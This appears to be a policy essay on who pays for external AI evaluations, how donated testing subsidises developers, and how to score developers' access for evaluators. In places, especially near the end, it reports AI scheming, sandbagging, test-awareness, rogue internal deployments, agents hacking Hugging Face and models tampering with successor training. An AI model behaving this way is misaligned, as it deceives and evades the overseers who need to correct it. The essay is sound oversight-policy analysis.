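
Developers run outsiders' published tests themselves, which can make an in-house evaluation look like an external one. To test Gemini 3 Pro's ability to do machine-learning research, Google DeepMind used METR's "Modular" scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, with minimal changes. Google DeepMind ran and paid for this evaluation. METR's work on the scaffold was a separate, earlier job funded by its donors.

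The cost of Google DeepMind's run therefore belongs in its in-house total, and METR's development cost belongs in the row for general work. Listing METR as an evaluator of Gemini 3 Pro would be a mistake, as would adding the cost of building the scaffold to the total of every developer that uses it. Research statistics treat free software similarly. When an organisation gives its research away, the cost stays with that organisation.

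People can also move between organisations, and this will become more common as evaluators work inside developers' offices. The OECD assigns the cost of their work according to who manages it. If outside staff are fully part of the host's project and the host directs them, only the host counts their cost. If they deliver a specific piece of work the host ordered, their employer counts the cost.

Under that test, METR employees working at Anthropic still count as METR's as long as METR directs them. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is harder to classify, because Accenture's staff will have the same level of access as Anthropic's employees. If Anthropic pays Accenture fees out of its promised $1 billion, and Accenture counts the work it does for those fees towards its own $1 billion, the real total is less than $2 billion.

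### Where the research rules don't fit

The biggest gap is that research statistics don't record which company's models were tested. They record who paid and who did the work, because most research isn't about one firm's product. In the grid for A, B and C, the donors' 30 appears in the evaluators' column, but the grid doesn't show that 25 of it concerned B's models. Anyone who wants to know how much testing each model received has to add that information separately, and there is no official rule for dividing shared work.

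Much of the testing would also fall outside the statistics. The OECD doesn't count standard testing and benchmarking as research, even when public laboratories do it, but it does count the development of new or substantially better test methods. By that definition, METR's original work on time horizons was research, but running the same tests on next month's model probably isn't. Official research figures therefore can't be used to check a total of external evaluations, though the rules for avoiding duplicates still apply.

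Free model use is another difference. The OECD leaves donated equipment and materials out of research totals because no money changes hands, though it suggests that countries might total their market value separately. Following that rule here would put the developers' contribution to METR's work close to zero, even though they provide free tokens. It makes more sense to include the tokens on a separate line and count them only once, so if the developer's total includes them, the evaluator's cost has to exclude them.

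Gifts with no conditions are also hard to classify. The OECD counts money given explicitly for research as external funds, with the donor as the source, but it treats a gift as the recipient's own money if the donor neither requires nor expects it to be spent on research. METR's unrestricted donations could arguably be classified either way, though its donors presumably expect research. "METR's donors" remains the better entry for comparing developers, because the money didn't come from the developer.

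The OECD counts a gift when the recipient spends it, not when it arrives. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and a compiler who put all of it in 2026 would overstate spending for that year and understate it for the following ones.

Finally, official statisticians compile totals for whole countries, where a misplaced $25 million makes little difference. It matters much more in a ranking of a few companies. Moving the $25 million from the donors' row to B's takes B from last place to first.

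## Judging whether donated evaluations subsidise a developer's duties

When donors or taxpayers pay for an outside test of a company's model, the company may have saved money, or it may have received a test it would never have bought. A record of who paid isn't enough to tell which happened. A foundation choosing what to fund would want to know, and so would an investor, because the company could have to pay for the tests itself once the donors stop or the law changes.

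A subsidy here means work that others pay for and that a developer would otherwise have had to do or buy. Much donated work does not meet this definition. METR's uninvited test of DeepSeek-V3, for example, almost certainly saved DeepSeek nothing.

### A test with three questions

For each donated evaluation, ask:

1. Does a law, a code or the developer's own safety framework require this work?
2. Would the developer otherwise have done the work itself or bought it?
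3. Is the evaluator serving a purpose of its own, such as national security or public information?

A donated evaluation is at least partly a subsidy if a rule requires the developer to do the work or the developer would have paid for it anyway, because somebody else has covered one of the developer's costs. Otherwise it isn't a subsidy, however useful the developer finds the results. An evaluation can be a subsidy even if the evaluator has its own purpose, but that purpose helps to show how much of the work the developer would have needed. For example, a government worried about attacks on its power stations will test for things that a software company would skip.

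The subsidy is what the developer saved, which can be very different from what the evaluator spent. In the imaginary UK AISI engagement that cost taxpayers $1.66 million, if the developer would otherwise have bought a $400,000 test of the same dangers, the subsidy is $400,000 and the other $1.26 million paid for extra scrutiny that the government wanted. If no rule required the test and the developer would have bought nothing, the subsidy is zero. If a rule required the entire engagement, the subsidy could exceed $1.66 million, since a developer's own staff cost more than a government's.

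It's hard to know what a developer would have done without donated evaluations, but there may be a clue when a free evaluator drops out. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, and none of the outside tests that OpenAI has named for that model covers automated AI research, one of METR's main subjects. That suggests OpenAI didn't buy a replacement, but the evidence is weak because METR's separate pilot project with OpenAI covers the same subject.

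Another clue is whether the developer buys similar tests elsewhere or offered to pay for this one. OpenAI, for example, reports that some of its assessors declined payment. A declined offer is good evidence that the developer would have bought the work. The developer still saved money, but because the evaluator chose to decline payment, a fair comparison would record "offered and declined" beside the subsidy.

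### What the European code requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Roughly, this means the models could do widespread harm to public health, safety or security. A company that doesn't sign the code may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement begins.

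Signatories promise outside evaluations "in addition to internal model evaluations", according to the text quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A free outside test can therefore save a signatory the cost of hiring an outside evaluator, but not the cost of its own testing.

This duty has two exceptions. The code doesn't require a test of a model already proven comparably safe, so a donated test of one isn't a subsidy under the code. The second exception applies when a developer can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. A developer might claim this when the only willing evaluators work for free and have no time, but the claim would be weak if it had never offered to pay anyone.

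The code also places some duties on the developer regardless of who pays the evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories owe evaluators adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. If a donor pays the evaluator's salaries and the developer provides this access, the developer has met its part of the duty and the donor has covered the rest.

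The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This seems to allow fees, since an evaluator with twenty clients doesn't depend on any one of them. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify. Evaluators who donate their work meet the definition more easily, which gives signatories a reason to prefer donated work even when they could afford to pay.

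### What Illinois requires

The most specific duty is in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

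Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks, rather than testing a model. The auditor looks at whether the company published a framework, followed it and reported on its models as the law requires, and also assesses its internal controls. A hacking test by UK AISI or a time-horizon study by METR might be useful evidence, but neither could replace the audit. Most of today's donated evaluations therefore don't subsidise this duty.

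The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law's wording is "may compensate", so it doesn't seem to stop a charity from auditing a developer for free, as long as the developer engages it. A free audit would clearly be a subsidy, because the developer would otherwise have to buy one.

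Penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Anthropic's third-quarter operating costs were nearly $8 million an hour, so the maximum first fine equals less than eight minutes of those costs. An audit could easily cost more than the fine for skipping it, so companies may comply more to avoid the embarrassment of breaking the law than to avoid the fine.

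From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. A framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. If one company commits to having an outsider test every new model and another commits only to considering it, a free test subsidises the first company's duty but perhaps not the second's. Automatically marking companies down for subsidies would therefore penalise the one that promised more.

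Developers can also withdraw these promises. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, but it also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Illinois will require large developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, but they will remain free to make the change. Whoever applies the test should use the version of the framework in force when the evaluation took place.

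### Other American laws

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on those of California and New York. Those two laws require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but don't require an audit, so donated evaluations can't subsidise an audit duty in those states.

Congress has passed no such law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals as of early December, each of which would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Taxpayers normally pay for government evaluators, so developers would pay only if Congress also let the regulator charge them. Anyone updating a comparison after a federal law passes would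 need to check whether it includes such fees.

Illinois will let a developer meet its audit requirement through a federal law only if that law's requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including independent third-party audits. Testing by federal employees alone probably wouldn't qualify. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could receive free government tests and still have to arrange its own audit.

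### Four evaluations put to the test

| Evaluation | Required? | Would the developer have done or bought it? | Evaluator's own purpose | Subsidy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon research | No | Unlikely | Public information | No |
| UK AISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.5 | Possibly, under the EU code | In part | National security | Probably a small one |
| Apollo Research's tests for a fee | Depends on the developer | Yes, it bought them | Research on scheming | No, if the fee covers the cost |
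| Illinois compliance audit, from 2028 | Yes | Yes, to obey the law | Little | Only if somebody else pays |

METR's research on time horizons is the easiest to judge, because it doesn't replace anything developers had to do. No law requires it, and a single developer has little reason to pay for a measure that also covers its rivals' models. METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about advanced AI so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, which is a public purpose. Developers do benefit, since they can cite the results.

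It is less clear whether METR's assessment of AI agents inside four companies was a subsidy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each participant received a private report before METR published the joint one. No rule required this when METR did the work. But Illinois will expect large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a company relied on a later private report from METR for one of those assessments, part of METR's work would become a subsidy, even though the work itself had not changed.

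UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 gave the British government information about what hackers might soon be able to do, which it has good reason to want whether or not OpenAI does. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, adds that some tests need classified information, which private organisations often can't use. OpenAI couldn't have bought those tests from anyone. But OpenAI also had Irregular test GPT-5.5's hacking abilities and probably paid for it, which suggests it would have bought a little more testing if the government hadn't run its own.

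A paid Apollo engagement normally involves no donation to assess, unless the fee doesn't cover the full cost. Suppose Apollo spent $500,000 on a test, charged the developer $400,000 and covered the rest from philanthropic support. Because the developer clearly wanted the test, the $100,000 would be a subsidy unless Apollo had added extra experiments for its own research. Apollo's rule of charging a fair market price makes such a gap less likely.

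The audit is the only one of the four where whether there is a subsidy depends almost entirely on who pays. The full price of the audit is a subsidy if a foundation pays it, but there is no subsidy if the developer does.

### The case for making developers pay

Free testing arguably lets very rich companies shift their costs to charities and the public. In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues note the argument that AI companies should bear most of the cost of evaluations because they stand to gain the most from advanced AI. The companies can also easily afford it, since the main evaluators' budgets are tiny beside theirs. The group behind the memo includes people from Apollo, SecureBio and UK AISI, which could all gain from a better-funded market for evaluations, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

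A sum that is trivial for OpenAI can be large for METR's donors. Scott Alexander's $25 million replication estimate is five times his estimate of METR's annual budget. METR has few researchers, and when they run a test that a developer would have bought, they have less time for tests that no developer would buy. METR also competes with AI companies for staff, so the salaries those companies pay raise the amount METR needs from donors.

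Some critics of the evaluators go further and think that charities and governments give the companies free testing and good publicity but get almost nothing binding in return, because no law stops a company from releasing a model that does badly. In their view, the evaluators' presence also makes weak rules look adequate, so the subsidy is more than financial.

A good reply is that lawmakers can't require an audit that nobody knows how to do. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and many of those people learned their trade at grant-funded evaluators. AVERI, an auditing body that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The reply supports funding the early work with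 donations, but not continuing to do so once the audits are compulsory.

### METR's and Apollo's answers

METR defends refusing company money by saying that it believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and that this funding has been crucial to pursuing the research it finds most promising. The second reason gets less attention but may be stronger, because a paying customer usually decides what to test and would not have asked for an uninvited evaluation of its own model.

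Refusing money doesn't make METR fully independent, as METR admits in its Frontier Risk Report. It needs good relations with the companies to get access, and it says this affected the project. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn, without METR announcing it, until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is poor evidence for ranking them.

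METR's agreements still gave it an important protection, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit reports for approval. METR notified the companies by sending them a draft a week before publication, and it made only minor edits in response. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that free tokens or good relations changed them.

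Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees but treats it as a policy for now. It suggests that other ways of paying might work better once the ecosystem "has reached an ideal state". It refuses fees that depend on results, which is essentially the rule Illinois has adopted for auditors.

Fair pay makes it easier to expand testing, because a firm that covers its costs can hire more testers when demand rises, while a charity has to raise the money first. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies may be tempted to produce favourable assessments to keep them as clients.

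METR's and Apollo's policies don't address the fact that the developer usually decides which evaluators get access, paid or not, and may not invite back one that annoys it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay it directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and, for two years, placed a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

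- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of sites and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

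Like the old system in Gujarat, the Illinois law lets the audited company choose the auditor and pay it. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. Illinois also has no equivalent of the technicians who repeated the measurements, although the state can ask to see the audit report and the company has to publish a redacted copy.

The results don't show that changing the payer would be enough, because the researchers changed four things at once. The repeated measurements may have caused much of the effect, since an auditor who expects a second reading has good reason to record the first one honestly. Paying METR or Apollo from a pool, with no other change, might achieve much less than 80%.

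The size of the effect is a poor guide to AI for several reasons. A soot reading is a number with a legal limit, while an auditor deciding whether a developer has "substantially complied" has to use judgement. Random assignment was also easy in Gujarat because there were hundreds of factories and many auditors, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and a similar number of serious evaluators, so a random draw could send biology experts to judge a model's hacking abilities.

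AI evaluators may also be more honest than the Gujarat auditors were. METR publishes its work under its own name and would lose much of its influence if it approved something false, while few people outside the industry would have recognised a Gujarat auditor's name. Factories that failed an audit also had reason to fear the regulator, but few AI evaluations have had legal consequences so far, so companies have less reason to pressure evaluators now than they will when the results start to trigger penalties.

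Repeating the tests, at least, should transfer well. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tasks on the same version of the model at modest cost, because the tasks would already exist. It would help if the tasks were hidden from the developer, so that it couldn't train the model on them. In a pilot that MINT Lab describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

### Levies, pooled funds and public fees

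Three arrangements could make developers pay without letting each one hire its own judge.

A levy is a compulsory charge on all developers of a certain size. Illinois already has a small one. From 2027, large frontier developers must pay the state agency a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The law doesn't define "pro rata", so the agency could presumably divide the cost equally or by revenue. The charge doesn't cover the audits, but lawmakers could extend such a charge to testing.

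The amounts would be small for the largest companies. IFP estimates that a fully capable CAISI would cost $84 million a year. If five developers shared that equally, each would pay $16.8 million, which is about two hours of Anthropic's third-quarter costs. The same payment would be nearly 3% of sales for a company with $600 million in revenue, so dividing the bill in proportion to revenue seems fairer. The main weakness of a levy is that the government has to spend it well, and a small agency without a leader wouldn't test models better merely because developers funded it.

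Pooled funds, such as the AI Safety Fund and the UK's Alignment Project, are easier to start because they need no law, and a grant recipient doesn't depend on a single developer. But contributions are voluntary, and a company that dislikes the findings can decline to renew. A government or an independent board is better placed to choose grants for awkward tests than a committee of the companies that would be tested. Pools suit research and developing new tests better than compulsory audits, because a company that gave nothing would still benefit.

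The third option, and the closest to the Gujarat design, is for a public body to collect a fee from the tested developer, choose a qualified evaluator and pay it a fixed price. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a milder version in which government institutes act as brokers between evaluators and companies, for example by negotiating access to models. They expect this to make evaluators less financially dependent on contracts with the companies. They also think governments might take on some of the evaluators' costs or legal liability for two to four years while the market grows, but doubt they could sustain this for longer.

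For compulsory audits, fees paid through a public body look like the best of the three options, provided someone also repeats a sample of the work. The developer pays to meet its own duty and can't reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The drawbacks are delay and the shortage of evaluators, which may leave the public body little choice. A levy makes more sense for government tests of national security risks, where the public needs the results whether or not the developer wants the test. Donations remain the best source for research such as METR's, which no developer has a duty to buy.

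### How to record each arrangement

A comparison can record all of these in the inventory by adding a short note beside the payer.

| Arrangement | Payer | Developer's own spending | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated work that the developer needed | Donors or taxpayers | None, apart from in-kind contributions | "Subsidy", with the estimated saving |
| Donated work that it didn't need | Donors or taxpayers | None, apart from in-kind contributions | "No subsidy" |
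| Direct fee | Tested developer | The fee | "Developer chose evaluator" |
| Levy | All developers that pay it | Each one's payment | "Required by law" |
| Pooled fund | Contributors, by share | Each one's contribution | Who chooses the grants |
| Fee through a public body | Tested developer | The fee | "Public body chose evaluator" |

When nobody can say whether a developer needed the work, the compiler should note "unclear" and could give a range for the subsidy. For UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, the range would run from zero to the price of any hacking tests OpenAI would otherwise have bought. The subsidy is an estimate of what the developer saved, so the compiler should never add it to the cost of the evaluation, which is already in the table.

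Levies need the most care because a developer may pay more or less than is spent on testing its models. Suppose a levy raises $20 million, with $12 million from A and $8 million from B, and the public body spends $5 million testing A's models and $15 million testing B's. Under own spending, A's figure is $12 million and B's is $8 million. Under total resources, A's is $5 million and B's is $15 million. If the law required all of this testing, A has paid $7 million towards B's duties, so B has received a subsidy even though no donor or taxpayer gave anything.

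## Crediting access, time and response to findings

A developer that pays nothing towards an outside test still decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, and whether to change anything afterwards. A table of payers and costs shows only the API credits and staff time involved. These decisions can affect the result more than the budget does, so a comparison should record them on a separate scale.

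### What a developer can give without paying

Early versions of a model, saved during training and called checkpoints, are among the most useful contributions a developer can make to an external evaluation. An evaluator who receives a checkpoint weeks before release can report a problem while there is still time to fix it.

A developer can also remove safeguards, which come in two layers. Filters outside the model block certain questions and answers, and training teaches the model to refuse. Turning off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. GPT-5.5 still held back in SecureBio's tests, for example, so the results may understate what it could tell someone who got past its refusals. A "helpful-only" model has neither layer, and OpenAI describes it as answering any request, even a harmful one.

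OpenAI reports that some outside assessors used reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, to spot sandbagging or scheming that might not have been visible any other way. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content, so that UK AISI could look for weaknesses more easily.

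These contributions cost little money, but bad findings can embarrass the developer, and the material it shares could be stolen from an evaluator. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Why cheap access can matter more than expensive testing

A hypothetical model could help with a dangerous task but has learned to refuse. Ten teams each spend $100,000 testing the ordinary version, and each has a 10% chance of getting past the refusals. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one team succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The teams would probably try similar methods and fail together, so the real figure would be lower. If one team with $100,000 and a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse, had an 80% chance of finding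 the ability, it would be more likely to succeed than the ten teams combined, for a tenth of the money.

The numbers are invented, but the access would be easy to provide because some developers already have the model version the evaluators need. Anthropic and Meta, for instance, use helpful-only models in some of their own tests.

More money also doesn't help when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, since repeating the test will produce the same reassuring result. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning traces has a chance of finding out why it behaved well. Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

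A large fee can therefore buy little independent scrutiny. Suppose a developer pays a firm $2 million to test the finished model for five days through the same interface that customers use. The $2 million should count as the developer's own spending, but the evaluation deserves little credit as independent scrutiny because the testers saw almost nothing that an ordinary customer couldn't see.

Evaluators can make it easier to judge whether their access was adequate by publishing its terms. For each assessment, SecureBio publishes the model settings and period of access it had, and how its judgement of the risk might have suffered if these were inadequate. Access also does little good if testers lack the expertise to use it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside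 access, according to EconoTimes.

### A score for access

The scale below rates each engagement from 0 to 3 on each of ten items, where 0 means it falls short of level 1. The levels for safeguards, time and query limits follow the answer options in the Future of Life Institute's survey, so a compiler can score existing answers without new research.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
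| Model versions | One version before release | Earlier versions too | Also the best models kept for internal use | Names and dates of versions |
| Safeguards | Filters off | Helpful-only model | Evaluator can retrain the model or inspect its internals | Evaluator's account of its set-up |
| Reasoning traces | Some | All, for the evaluator's tests | Also from training or internal use | Analysis of traces in the report |
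| Information and staff help | Staff answer questions | Unpublished documents or data | Close to an employee's access | List of what the evaluator received |
| Time | Over one week | Over two weeks | Over five weeks | Start and end dates |
| Query limits | Same as customers | Higher | None | Either side's statement |
| Test privacy | Company keeps records but agrees not to study them | No records if the evaluator asks | No records by default | Contract or policy |
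| Timing | Before public release | Before broad internal use | During training | Dates of testing and of internal release |
| Publication | Company's own summary | Evaluator's report, with company approval | Evaluator's report, with no company veto | Contract terms |
| Response to findings | Company replies | Company lists what it changed and rejected, with reasons | Evaluator checks the changes | Published reply or retest |

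A specific statement from the developer is enough to earn a level, but the compiler should mark that level as unconfirmed until the evaluator reports the same thing. If the two disagree, the evaluator's account is probably better. If neither has said anything, the compiler should enter a question mark, since a zero would imply that the developer refused.

The first nine items measure access, and the last one belongs in its own column. None of the items should be converted into dollars, because the developer's spending already includes its hosting costs.

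### Scoring OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2026 survey answers on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are detailed enough to score their developers on most of the access items.

| Item | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | 2 (early checkpoints and launch candidates) | At least 1 |
| Safeguards | 2 (helpful-only) | 1 (filters disabled) |
| Reasoning traces | 2 (for evaluators who need them) | ? |
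| Information and staff help | 2 (unpublished details of safeguards) | ? |
| Longest continuous access | 2 (over two weeks) | 2 (over two weeks) |
| Query limits | 2 (raised but capped) | 2 (raised but capped) |
| Test privacy | 2 (no records on request, if feasible) | 3 (no records) |
| Timing | 1 (after broad internal use) | At least 1 |
| Publication | 2 (own report after approval) | 1 (company's summary) |

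OpenAI scores 17 out of 27. Google DeepMind scores at least 11, but could score as many as 21 if its missing answers were all favourable, so the totals don't show which company gives better access. On the five items that both answered fully, OpenAI leads 10 to 9. Leaving out test privacy would widen that lead to 8 against 6, and counting it twice would tie them. Publishing the separate scores makes more sense than ranking the companies by their totals.

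The survey answers also describe each company's best case, because the Future of Life Institute asked for the highest level of access and the longest period that any evaluator had. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 ran from 2 to 9 April, much less than two weeks. A compiler who knows the dates should score SecureBio's engagement at 1 for time, whatever the company answered.

OpenAI's publication terms depend on when the testing took place. Evaluators may publish what they find in the released model without asking. Results from before release need OpenAI's approval, which must be in writing under the sample contract clauses it published in 2025. METR has published under these terms and reported that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. Google DeepMind writes the summary of the findings itself and has the final say on it. Some government testers prefer to keep their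 findings private, which shouldn't lower a developer's score.

OpenAI does worst on timing because its outside tests finished after many of its own teams had started using the model. Meta reported the opposite order, although the index grades Meta far lower on risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI agreed in its reply that internal use becomes risky in itself once models are good enough at hacking, and described a monitoring system that reviews what its coding agents do. That system is a real safeguard, but it doesn't replace outside testing before the agents start work.

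### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went deeper than most pre-release tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff used the most capable internal models at all four companies and saw unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models internally. They studied what the models could do, how well their behaviour matched what their developers intended, and how the companies monitored them.

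METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing a released model, because the conclusion depends on how much freedom the agents have inside a company and who is watching them. The pilot earns a 3 for model versions and at least a 2 for information.

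Publication is harder to score. The companies had no veto over the public report, which supports a score of 3, but until they approved the use of their confidential information they could leave unannounced, which has much the same effect as a veto. If METR had found something alarming at one company and that company had left, the report would have covered only the others, with no sign that one was missing. A fair score is 2 for the period when companies could still leave and 3 after that.

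The same term limits what a compiler can infer from a company's absence. METR also names Amazon among the companies that have piloted risk assessments with it, but Amazon isn't in the joint report. Amazon may have joined later or taken part in something separate, so it should get neither credit nor blame.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026 several developers have promised to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under it, the evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

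Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms score a 3 for publication.

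OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One is Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot scores 3 for time, but its score for information depends on how narrow the scope turns out to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

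Apollo Research argued for embedding evaluators in three posts around the beginning of October. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model covertly working against its developer could also do damage while only employees are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model.

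Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it during internal use.
4. Somebody would notice if the model reasoned about it.

An outsider with access only to the finished model can check part of the second claim. Checking the first requires the training data and the signals used to reward the model, and checking the third requires records of what the agents did inside the company. For the fourth, the evaluator needs to see reasoning traces and the monitoring. Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how a developer responded to warning signs during training.

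Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it stands to gain if developers accept this argument. But METR, which takes no fees, made a similar point in January 2025, arguing that models can be dangerous before release. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

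A promise to embed evaluators shouldn't earn any points until they have started work. Once they have, the compiler can check the arrangement against the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, evaluators should not be owned or governed by any AI company or have other significant business with the company they evaluate. A compiler would need to find out, for example, whether Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and terms. Each company should have several evaluators, who should be free to say where they disagree.

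Gyges objects that none of this makes METR a real check on Anthropic. He argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The staffing problem may ease, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which also makes the $5 million estimate of its 2025 budget look out of date. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside big banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. The score should therefore include a note on whether the developer can end the access at will.

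### Credit for permission and credit for change

One objection to scoring access is that it rewards developers merely for permitting scrutiny. A company could let evaluators see everything, publish their criticism in full, and release the model unchanged. It would get good publicity and top marks for access, but its customers would be no safer.

Allowing external evaluation has some value to the public even if the company does nothing about the findings, because regulators and customers can act on them. This justifies crediting the company for openness, but not treating its access score as a measure of how safe it is.

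Credit for response to findings should depend on whether three things are public: what the evaluator found, what the company did about it, and why it didn't act on the rest. The review of gpt-oss comes close to meeting this standard. OpenAI recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for those it had not, and METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. That earns at least a 2. Rejecting a recommendation shouldn't lower a company's score if it explains why, because evaluators can be wrong.

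Apollo Research's work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is a more awkward case. Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because of its scheming. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* later compared that version with the released one, with Anthropic's permission. In one setting, where testers gave the model no goal and no encouragement, the released version schemed half as often. When they pushed it strongly towards a goal, the rate did not change significantly. Apollo was also unsure whether its original advice had been too cautious.

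The retest is the kind of evidence level 3 requires, but it shows only a partial improvement, and a drop in scheming doesn't prove that Anthropic acted on Apollo's advice. A score of 3 with the note "partly fixed" seems fair, provided Anthropic confirms the change was deliberate.

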